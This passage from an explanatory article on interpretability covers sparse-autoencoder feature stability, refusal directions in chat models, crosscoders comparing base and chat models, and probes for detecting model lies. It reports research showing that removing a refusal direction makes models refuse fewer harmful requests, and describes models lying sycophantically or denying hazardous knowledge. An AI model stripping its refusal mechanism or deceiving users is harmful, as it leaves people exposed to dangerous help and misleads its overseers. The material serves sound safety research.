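Here *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. The principle assumes that no atom always accompanies another. Another theorem covers families with one parent and two children.

The guarantee is weak. If atom frequency falls with the square of rank, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to √*m*, which is 64 times an unknown constant for a dictionary of 4,096. The paper's simulations recovered far more, so the theory predicts that many features will be stable but not how many.

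Three predictions follow. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different datasets should share the latents that are common in both datasets. Large enough dictionaries should contain both parents and children, even if the parents disappear at intermediate sizes.

### Testing the predictions

The researchers tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts and counted two latents as matching if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

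In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of the directions for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. The table gives the Gemini results for three sizes.

| Latents | Matched in every larger dictionary | The same, with 128 latents allowed per text | Matched under another seed at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 87.0% |
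| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 54.5% |

The last column fits both positions. The share of latents that match across two seeds falls as the dictionary grows, as Paulo and Belrose found, but the number rises from 470 to 17,856. On the atomic view, a larger dictionary adds common atoms that appear in every run and rare ones that appear in only some. The latents that persisted were usually the more common ones. But training favors frequent directions in any SAE, whether or not they are atoms.

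The second test compared dictionaries trained on different collections of text, such as datasets with and without Wikipedia. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched. With principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, at most 15 per cent matched, and usually about 1 per cent. Directions that merely account for a lot of variation therefore transfer between datasets much less well.

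For the third test, the researchers looked for latents that recognised word prefixes, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. On average, latents at every level of these hierarchies were most accurate in the two largest dictionaries. The latent that best identified words beginning with "a" in the Gemini model shows a parent disappearing and returning:

| Latents | Share of "ab" words found | Share of "ap" words found | Share of "as" words found |
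|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The paper explains this with "molecules", which are latents whose directions mix several atoms. If a dictionary has only one latent for pets, it uses that latent for all of them. With two latents, it may split pets into "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and with three it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

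Dictionary size may not be the only reason the parent returned, because the limit on active latents also rose, from 32 per text in the 2,048-latent dictionary to 128 in the largest. When the researchers allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the parent no longer disappeared. They conclude that much feature splitting may come from too strict a limit on active latents. On their account, the many San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary are molecules, and a weaker sparsity penalty should separate them.

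Relaxing the limit also made directions less persistent in most of the comparisons. The cutoff of 0.7 may also make the theory look better supported than it is. In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the "ab" latent was roughly 0.85 of the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 of its "a" direction. If those two directions are nearly perpendicular, the mixture has a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with "ab", so a molecule can count as a persistent atom. A separate check, which matched latents by when they fired, gave slightly lower persistence in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, at 59.7 and 66.4 per cent.

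In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts and found "feature families", each with a broad parent and several narrower children in the same dictionary. Common features may be less stable in chat models, because these have a state for every token instead of one per text.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary for four text-generating language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate dictionaries did, so one list of features can evidently serve several models. But the training procedure rewarded latents that worked across all four, so the result doesn't show that SAEs trained separately on each model would find the same list.

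### Counting bits

A researcher who doubts that atoms exist still needs a rule for merging. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose treating an SAE as a code for sending a model's activations to someone else. Among dictionaries with the same accuracy, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits. If *L*₀ latents are active on a token, each strength takes *b* bits and the dictionary has *D* latents, the cost per token is at most about:

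$$L_0\,(b+\log_2 D)$$

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible 128-token text. Only one would be active, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. Counting bits therefore penalises dictionaries that are too large as well as those with too many active latents.

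We can apply the rule to the two apology latents from the customer-service example. Over 10,000 tokens, A fires on 200, B on 180 and both on 150, so at least one of them fires on 230. The number of bits needed to record whether a latent fires is the entropy of its on-off pattern, and each strength again takes 7 bits.

| | Two separate latents | One merged latent | Merged latent plus a note of which fired |
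|---|---|---|---|
| Which tokens | 2,715 bits | 1,580 bits | 1,870 bits |
| Strengths | 2,660 bits | 1,610 bits | 2,660 bits |
| Total | 5,375 bits | 3,190 bits | 4,530 bits |

Merging saves 2,185 bits, but 1,340 of those distinguish A from B. If A and B write the same direction, the reconstruction doesn't need that information and the analyst can merge them. If they write different directions, discarding it makes the reconstruction worse, and the merger may no longer meet the required accuracy. The code in the last column saves 845 bits without losing information. It first records whether any apology latent fired, and then which one. The saving equals the mutual information between the two firing patterns, so it would be zero if A and B fired independently.

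The last column amounts to a parent with two children. Ayonrinde and colleagues prove a similar result for "animal" and "bird". Recording "bird" only when "animal" is active always takes fewer bits than using separate latents for birds and for other animals. An ordinary sparsity penalty is lower with the separate latents, as it is in absorption. Tree SAEs, however, have the structure needed for the shorter code.

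The rule can also determine when to add a combined latent. Suppose "blue" and "square" each occur on 10 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, recording them separately takes 0.938 bits per input, and adding a "blue square" latent raises the total to 0.954 bits. If they occur together on 8 per cent of inputs, adding the combined latent lowers the total to 0.685 bits. A sparsity penalty would favour adding it in both cases, because the number of active latents falls.

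In a test on images of handwritten digits, the dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries learned whole digits and denser ones learned small fragments. The result is sensible, but it holds for one small dataset at one level of accuracy.

Description length doesn't identify indivisible concepts, because the result depends on the data. It favours merging apology and refund in an archive where every apology comes with a refund, but may not in a more varied one. It also doesn't account for what the model does with the features unless the researcher defines accuracy by the model's own predictions. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow this option, and it is the better choice for deciding whether to merge features.

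### Where the positions conflict

On both views, small dictionaries miss features, a sparsity penalty can combine features, and researchers may have to adjust an SAE's settings. The views differ on what happens when a dictionary has enough latents and a suitable limit on how many can be active. If atoms exist, its common latents should stop changing, and further growth should add only rarer ones. Otherwise, common latents should keep dividing or changing with the seed, and different tasks should keep favouring different dictionaries.

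Even a settled list of atoms would not determine the number of concepts. Zhang and colleagues allow a concept to correspond to a combination of latents that are active together. Ten latents can represent at most ten concepts individually, but up to 55 if pairs also count. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a latent's firing pattern may be coherent without matching any human word. "Einstein" could be a good concept for a person even if the model represents it only as a combination of "scientist", "German" and other atoms.

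An experiment on an open chat model could distinguish between the positions. Researchers could train 48 SAEs on one layer, combining four dictionary sizes from 16,000 to 1 million latents, four limits on active latents and three seeds. Varying size and sparsity separately would avoid the problem with the vanishing "a" latent. The text should include cases where only one of two concepts that usually occur together is present, such as apologies without refunds.

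The researchers would have to choose the limit for each size in advance, for example by description length, so that a defender of atoms couldn't blame any failure on the wrong limit. They would then follow the common latents across sizes and seeds, using a stricter cutoff than 0.7 and checking that matching latents fire on the same tokens. They should also swap each latent for its match and compare the model's replies.

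The atomic theory predicts that even the largest dictionaries would have a general apology latent that fires on apologies for late deliveries, and that a similar latent would appear under every seed. If that latent kept splitting at every reasonable limit, or if different seeds divided apologies in different ways, that would be evidence against the theory for this model.

The result could also be mixed, with a stable core of common features and a tail of rare ones that depends on the seed. The findings of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest this. An analyst should then be reluctant to merge two core latents just because they fire together, since there is some reason to think each is a feature of the model. In the tail, it would make more sense to study the whole subspace that a group of latents covers, because another training run could divide it differently.

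## Is refusal one concept or several?

Early interpretability work suggested that chat models represent refusal as a single direction in their activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed this direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse fewer harmful ones.

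If one direction controlled every refusal, an analyst could merge all of a model's refusal features into one unit. But Arditi and colleagues studied only refusals of unsafe requests. A chat model also declines when it can't hear a recording, when a question lacks essential information, or when a user asks about personal experiences the model doesn't have, such as a childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether all these refusals share a direction.

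### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues took prompts from four public datasets and divided them into eleven categories. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things a language model can't do: "unsupported" requests, such as transcribing audio, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. Two more, "incomplete" and "indeterminate", cover requests that are unfinished or too ambiguous to answer. The eleventh comes from a dataset for studying over-refusal, where a model refuses requests it should answer.

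For each category, they computed a direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 benign ones. They used three older open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The most similar pair was hate speech and crime, at 0.92, while incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had an average similarity of about 0.97 or more.

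A cosine of 0.5 indicates less similarity than it may seem to. Ten of the eleven directions start from roughly the same point, the average for a shared pool of benign prompts. If two refusal categories are equally far from that point and their directions have a cosine of 0.5, the three averages form an equilateral triangle, as the averages of three unrelated sets of prompts could. The two kinds of refusal are then as far from each other as each is from ordinary answered prompts.

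The number of groups depends on the cutoff, as it did for co-firing latents. If we link any two categories whose directions have a cosine of at least 0.65, all eleven form one group. At 0.7 there are three groups, and at 0.8 there are seven. Joad and colleagues used a clustering method that compares whole groups, and found that two groups fit best. One contained the safety and over-refusal categories, and the other the four categories for impossible or unclear requests.

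The directions might also reflect what the prompts are about rather than how the model refuses them. Joad and colleagues checked this by rewriting prompts to keep the subject but invite another kind of refusal, then steering Gemma with the new direction. When they turned unsafe requests into requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited those limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites raised the intended kind of refusal by only 4 to 7 replies, and two did not raise it at all. Subject matter therefore doesn't explain everything, but this experiment leaves open that it could still explain much.

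### Different directions, similar effects

Joad and colleagues next steered the models along each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that each model refused half of each kind without steering. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 per cent of the benign ones. Results for the other models were mostly similar, but the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rates almost unchanged.

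Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob. But when nearly every reply is a refusal, there is little room for the directions to differ. At lower strengths they did, as these results for Gemma show:

| Direction | Benign prompts refused at strength 30 | At strength 60 | Most common reason given when refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 38% | 47% | The request is unclear |
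| Humanizing | 38% | 66% | The model's limitations |
| Hate speech | 65% | 100% | Safety or ethics |
| Professional advice | 82% | 100% | Safety or ethics |

We would expect the effects to be somewhat similar, because the directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding 100 units along one also adds 50 units along the other. But overlap between the directions for incomplete requests and over-refusal can't fully explain why both made Gemma refuse nearly everything, because those two are almost perpendicular. Still, both overlap with the direction for crime, with cosines of 0.40 and 0.72.

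The last column of the table comes from a separate test on harmful prompts that the models already refused. The humanizing direction changed Gemma's reasons completely. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the steered model answered that, as an AI assistant, it was not capable of doing so. In Llama and Qwen, the same direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds. So directions that look interchangeable when a researcher measures only whether a model refuses can lead to different reasons for refusing, and the size of the difference depends on the model.

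After Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from unsafe requests, Gemma refused at most 15 per cent of the prompts in each safety category, all of which it had refused before. But it still refused 34 to 45 per cent of the prompts in the four categories for impossible or unclear requests, so these refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction. Strong steering could not reveal this, because two directions that both cause refusals when added may activate the same mechanism in different ways.

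### A shared core of latents

Joad and colleagues then examined SAEs for Gemma, each with 16,384 latents. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often each fired on refused prompts than on answered benign ones, looking only at the token just before the model's reply. Steering along the average decoder direction of the top ten latents raised refusals and over-refusals together, as the original directions had. Steering with random latents had much weaker effects.

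Many latents ranked highly in several categories, while others were specific to one, such as a latent for translating or transcribing audio. Joad and colleagues describe this as a shared core with a specialised tail. When they compared the top 1,000 latents in each category at the layer used for steering, any two categories shared between 767 and 977, compared with about 61 expected by chance.

The true core may be much smaller. Only a small share of latents fire on any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish refusals from answers. If many latents tie near zero and the sort always puts ties in the same order, the lists will share latents that have nothing to do with refusal. Comparing only latents whose firing rates clearly differ between refusals and answers would be more informative.

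The overlap in latents also doesn't match the similarity in directions. One of the safety categories has the highest average cosine with the other ten directions, at 0.72, but its list of latents has the lowest overlap with every other list. This may be because the lists count weakly and strongly firing latents equally, while the directions depend on strength.

Some shared latents may not represent refusal in general. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each latent separately for each set of prompts, based on the prompts that activated it most. GPT-4 labelled one latent "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime but "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on unsupported requests. The latent might represent something both kinds of prompt have in common, or it might be polysemantic. Absorption could also keep a general refusal latent from firing on prompts where a specialised one fires.

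The criteria give different counts for the same eleven categories:

| What must be the same | Result in Gemma | Number of refusal concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Cosines mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 | From one to seven, at cutoffs of 0.65 to 0.8 |
| Effect on whether the model refuses | Nearly equal under strong steering | One |
| Effect on the reason it gives | Harm, limitations or lack of clarity | Three |
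| Dependence on the safety direction | Many refusals of impossible or unclear requests remain | At least two |
| Latents active before the reply | Large overlap, with some specialised latents | One, with several variants |

An analyst who only wants to predict whether strong steering will cause a refusal can treat refusal as one concept, but explaining why a model refused a particular request requires several.

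### Independence under intervention

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter condition for counting two directions separately. Two directions are *representationally independent* if changing the model's state along one does not affect the other, either in the same layer or in later ones. Perpendicular directions can fail this condition, because a neuron in the next layer might respond to the first direction and write along the second, so that changing the first alters the second. They found multiple independent refusal directions, which suggests that refusal depends on more than one mechanism.

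Most of the directions Joad and colleagues computed can't meet this condition, because they already overlap in the layer where they were computed. But even independent directions could represent the same concept. Two separate mechanisms could both represent "decline this request", just as a building can have two independent fire alarms.

### Judging a request and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest another division in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, between a harmfulness feature, which represents a judgement about what the user wrote, and a refusal feature, which helps to determine what the model does next. Joad and colleagues note that harm-related directions may already be present at the last token of the user's message, before the position they studied.

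In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found separate sets of SAE features for harm and for refusal in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The harm features influenced the refusal features.

A co-firing test could easily miss the difference, since a chat model refuses most requests it represents as harmful. A test of effects on the output could also miss it, because strengthening either set makes refusal more likely. The features differ in their place in the computation, like the "Texas" and "say a capital" features in the question about Dallas. If an analyst merged them, the resulting monitor would fire both on dangerous requests and on requests to describe a missing photograph. It would also give no warning when a model represented a request as harmful but answered it anyway, which an analyst can detect only by tracking the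 two features separately.

Joad and colleagues' data show how easily the two can become mixed in a single direction. Their main directions compare harmful prompts that the model refused with benign prompts that it answered, so harmfulness and refusal change together. In an additional experiment on Gemma, they made comparisons in which only the model's response changed:

| Comparison | What changes | Cosine with the usual refusal direction |
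|---|---|---|
| Harmful and refused, minus harmful and answered | Refusal | 0.47 |
| Benign and refused, minus benign and answered | Refusal | 0.10 |

The usual direction therefore probably owes much to harmfulness, or to other differences between the two kinds of prompt.

The two comparisons in the table also give different directions. If every refusal added the same direction to the model's state, both comparisons should recover it, but the cosine between their directions is only 0.28. Noise accounts for little of the gap. Directions computed from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.86 for harmful prompts and 0.77 for benign ones, and the correction used earlier for inconsistent effects raises the 0.28 only to about 0.34. But neither comparison isolates refusal perfectly, because the prompts a model refuses may differ in other ways from those it answers. For example, the harmful prompts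 it answered may have been less obviously harmful.

### Different neurons, the same behaviour

Even for a single kind of refusal, two methods can identify very different parts of the network. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used two standard attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, to estimate how each row of weights (which produces one number in a layer's output) affects a model's choice between refusing and complying. They then switched off the rows that most favoured compliance with harmful requests.

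In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the rows found by either method raised the refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime from below 50 per cent to between 82 and 95 per cent. Switching off random rows in the same layers had much less effect. In one comparison, refusal rates were 81 per cent for hate and 93 per cent for crime with the selected rows switched off, but averaged 27 and 26 per cent with random rows switched off.

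Yet the two methods chose mostly different rows. Across four models and five kinds of harm, the Jaccard overlap between their lists of top rows was 3 to 6 per cent, so about 6 to 11 per cent of the rows on one list were also on the other. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows are each sufficient to produce it.

This result doesn't show that the network contains two copies of a refusal concept. The model refused more when the rows were off, so they are not "refusal neurons" and may have suppressed refusals. The two sets could also belong to the same pathway. In Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients favoured early layers and relevance propagation favoured late ones, and interrupting a pathway at either end can have the same result. This explanation works less well for Qwen3 8B, where both methods favoured early layers but still chose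 different rows.

The rows evidently affect other behavior as well. Switching off those for hate or crime lowered Llama's accuracy on a mathematics test by 22 to 34 percentage points and made the model refuse many more benign requests that resemble harmful ones.

The method affected which rows were selected more than the kind of harm did. In Qwen3 8B, the sets of rows selected for hate and crime using relevance propagation had a Jaccard overlap of 44.5 per cent, far more than the overlap between the two methods' sets for either topic. The sets for medical and legal requests overlapped by 28.7 per cent, but neither overlapped with the hate or crime set by more than 13 per cent. A researcher might conclude from one method that there are two broad kinds of refusal, or from comparing methods on a single topic that there are two unrelated sets of refusal neurons, but neither conclusion is reliable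 without testing what the rows do.

### Refusals that begin with "As"

Some apparent refusal features may do little more than determine the model's first word. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied how models respond to factual questions they can't answer. They may admit that they don't know, or they may confabulate (invent an answer). Qwen3 1.7B usually begins its refusals with phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff".

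Kazei found a refusal direction for this model in three ways. One came from a classifier that separated refusals from wrong answers, one was the decoder direction of an SAE latent, and one came from searching directly for a direction that made a refusal-like opening more likely. The directions were between 50 and 81 degrees apart, but adding any one of them made the model begin with a refusal-like opening on most of the questions it had previously answered wrong.

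The three directions also had similar effects after the first word. With each direction, only about a third of the replies became complete refusals, and most of the others went on to give an answer. Kazei obtained about the same proportion by forcing the model to begin with a refusal opening, without changing its internal state. The three directions therefore seem interchangeable for choosing an opening, and the opening explains most of their later effect.

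Kazei used the SAE to divide the refusal direction into seven latents for different aspects of tone and wording, including apology, politeness, official-sounding language and the opening of the refusal. The apology latent was active on 97 per cent of refusals and the opening latent on 100 per cent, so a co-firing test on refusals alone would favour merging them. But adding the opening latent's direction changed the most likely first word in all 30 cases, while adding the apology latent's direction never produced an opening such as "Sorry".

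The opening latent was not specific to refusals, since it also fired on 49 per cent of wrong answers. The list of seven is also tentative, because the SAE came from the model's base version and captured only about half the variation in these activations. Kazei did not test whether this direction matches the one for unsafe requests. All 147 of the model's refusals concerned events after its training data ended, so the seven latents might reflect how it talks about recent events as much as how it refuses.

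### Did chat training create refusal features?

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further into a chat model that follows instructions and holds conversations. If the second stage created refusal features, they should exist in the chat model but not in the base model. To test this, a researcher has to decide whether a feature in one model is the same as a feature in the other, which is again the problem of when to count two features as one concept.

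The *crosscoder* addresses this problem. It is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for both models. Each latent *j* has a single activation *f_j* on a token but two decoder directions, one for each model. Leaving out constant offsets, the two reconstructions are:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}\qquad\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent's decoder direction for the base model has a length near zero, the latent contributes nothing to that model's reconstruction. Researchers had taken such "chat-only" latents to represent concepts that chat training introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them are artefacts of the crosscoder's sparsity penalty, which is proportional to:

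$$\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

Suppose both models represent "apology" with a direction of length 1, and it has strength 4 on some token. The crosscoder can use one shared latent or two separate ones:

| | Length of base direction | Length of chat direction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 1 | 1 | 4 × (1 + 1) = 8 |
| First separate latent | 1 | 0 | 4 × (1 + 0) = 4 |
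| Second separate latent | 0 | 1 | 4 × (0 + 1) = 4 |

The two separate latents have a total penalty of 8, the same as the shared one, and give the same reconstructions, so the training loss is the same either way. If the crosscoder learns the separate latents, it stores one concept twice, and the second latent looks like a product of chat training. Minder and colleagues call this *latent decoupling*. They found direct signs of it in pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent with a cosine similarity of 1.

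A concept can also look new because the base model represents it more weakly. The penalty may then shrink the base direction to zero, leaving the base model's share of the concept in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

### Testing whether a latent is new

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*. They take a latent's contribution to the chat model and ask what multiple of it best fits the base model's activations:

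$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\left\lVert \beta f(x_i)\,d^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

They calculate β for the chat model the same way and divide the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models contain it equally.

For example, suppose the latent's activations on three tokens are 2, 4 and 0. If the base model's activations along the same direction are 1, 2 and 0, its best multiple is 0.5. If the chat model's are 2, 4 and 0, its best multiple is 1. The ratio of base to chat is then 0.5, so the concept is present in the base model at half strength, even if the crosscoder gave the latent a base direction of zero.

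Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and to the reconstruction error shows what went wrong. The missing concept appears in the reconstruction under latent decoupling, because another latent supplies it, and in the error under complete shrinkage. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as specific to the chat model only if its ratio was below 0.5 for the reconstruction and below 0.2 for the error.

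They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder that caps the number of active latents, which discourages decoupling because two separate latents count twice toward the cap. This crosscoder produced fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed.

The latents that passed also mattered more for behaviour. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, added the contributions of selected latents and measured how much this closed the gap with the unmodified chat model's predictions. They used the 3,176 latents in the second crosscoder that appeared most specific to the chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of a reply, the more specific half closed 50 per cent of the gap and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the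 standard crosscoder, latent scaling identified the useful latents, but decoder lengths did not.

Several latents specific to the chat model were related to refusal but responded to different triggers. One fired on requests for harmful instructions. Another fired on a message expressing dislike of French people but did not activate on a question about building a bomb. Merging them would hide the difference between prejudice and dangerous instructions, even if both make a refusal more likely.

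Chat training may not have created these concepts. Minder and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Of the chat-only latents, 40 per cent fired mainly on the markers that separate messages in a conversation, so a concept that the base model already used in ordinary prose could look new because the chat model also activates it at those markers. Joad and colleagues also cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that base models already refuse some requests and that refusal directions transfer between base and chat models.

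A researcher could look for earlier versions of these latents in the base model by measuring their chat directions on other kinds of text, such as stories in which one character refuses another's request. If a direction were consistently active there, chat training would probably have made an existing concept active in a new context. Otherwise, there would be better evidence that training had created a new feature.

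## Is deception one concept or several?

A researcher can usually tell from a reply whether a model refused. Deception is harder to recognise, because the same sentence could be a lie, a mistake or a line of dialogue in a story. Researchers have therefore looked for features inside the model that would reveal which it is. But a feature that fires on deceptive replies could track any of several things, each of which can occur without the others. These invented examples concern a shop's chatbot and a missing parcel:

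| What the feature might track | Example |
|---|---|
| Stating a falsehood | The chatbot misreads the tracking record and gives the wrong delivery date. |
| Intending to mislead | It replies that the van left this morning, which is true, so that the customer will think the parcel is on it. |
| Withholding information | It openly declines to give out the driver's phone number. |
| Playing a role | The customer asks for a story, and it writes the lines of a dishonest courier. |
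| Representing that a statement is false | The customer claims the parcel has arrived, and it corrects the mistake. |

Only the second example is clearly deceptive. But in test data, the five often occur together. A model that follows an instruction to lie may play a role, state a falsehood, represent it as false and leave out the truth, all in one reply. A feature for any one of these would fire on the lies and not on honest replies, so it could be mistaken for a deception feature.

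Researchers also define deception differently. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, counts a model as deceptive if it gives a false answer to a prompt that asks for one, even though such an answer need not mislead anybody. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, define deception as withholding information when a user explicitly instructs the model to, so a model can deceive without stating anything false.

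### Truth directions

Much of the research concerns only the last row of the table, whether a model represents a statement as true or false. Early classifiers could often tell the two apart from a model's activations, but some failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. They approximated the activations *a* for a statement as:

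$$a\approx\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

Here *μ* is the average for the statement's topic, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction *t_G* always points from false to true. The direction *t_P* behaves differently when a statement contains "not": among affirmative statements the true ones lie further along it, but among negated statements the false ones do.

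A classifier trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly the sum *t_G* + *t_P*. True and false negated statements differ along *t_G* − *t_P*. The dot product of these two directions is |*t_G*|² − |*t_P*|², which is zero if *t_G* and *t_P* are equally long. The classifier then can't separate true negated statements from false ones, even though the model has a general truth direction. Using both directions, Bürger and colleagues classified simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy and more realistic lies with 95 per cent.

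We could describe the same plane with one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, which would suggest two concepts. Bürger and colleagues chose a general direction because some statements, such as comparisons between numbers, differ only along *t_G*.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that instructing a model to judge correctness changes them. A researcher who examines one layer under one instruction could therefore mistake a difference in where the direction emerges, or in how the instruction is worded, for a difference in concept.

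In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe for one kind of truth generally worked on the other four, but probes scored only about 0.55 on two unusual kinds of lie.

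In the first, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Ying and colleagues count this as sycophantic lying, though the user may sometimes have persuaded the model. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a *true* statement went against the user's expectations and counted as a lie. On the second, a probe that tracked only literal falsehood would have scored near 0 and one that tracked only broken expectations near 1, so a score close to 0.5 fits neither.

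A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did well on each one. But after Ying and colleagues removed the general directions, they still found directions that worked for one kind and were near chance on the rest. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist.

They also tried to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of truth or lie would work on another. The ordinary cosine similarity between the two probes' directions accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in AUROC. A version weighted by Σ, the covariance of the test data, accounted for 98 per cent:

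$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so the expression is the Pearson correlation of those scores on the test data. The correlation between the probes' scores therefore predicted success much better than the similarity between their directions. The prediction holds only for the data used to calculate Σ, and two probes that agree on that data may disagree on other data.

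Steering gave different results. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues measured the gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers. Steering along specific directions widened it by 0.05 on average, while steering along general ones narrowed it by 0.07. The effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions for factual truth. Still, a direction that is good for detecting lies in general may do little to make a model more truthful.

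### Can one detector catch different kinds of lie?

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. They compared probes on Gemma 2 27B's ordinary activations with probes on 131,072 SAE latents from the same layer. The table gives AUROC scores for their simplest probe, logistic regression. The last column shows what a probe could achieve when trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

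| Kind of lie | Ordinary activations | SAE latents | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a wrong answer under pressure from a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

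The probes on the SAE's latents transferred about as well as the ordinary probes or slightly worse. If the SAE had isolated a general deception concept, they should have transferred better.

The scores in the last row are below chance, so the probes tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. In another model, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, the same probe scored 0.13 to 0.14 on this kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of hazardous knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the probes learned something about style. Fabrications tend to contain confident, specific claims, whereas a model that denies knowing something gives few details.

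Moustafa and colleagues also trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. None of the three worked best on every test, and training on the full mixture was never the best choice. Ying and colleagues' joint probe did succeed, but its training data included every kind of lie in its tests, while Moustafa and colleagues tested their probes on new kinds. A direction that detects many known kinds of lie may therefore miss a new kind.

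### Ten features for keeping a secret

Lim and colleagues looked for individual features instead of a single direction. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 100 prompts that contained a secret word, described it as hidden, private or confidential, and then asked for it. They classified replies that revealed the word as non-deceptive and all others as deceptive.

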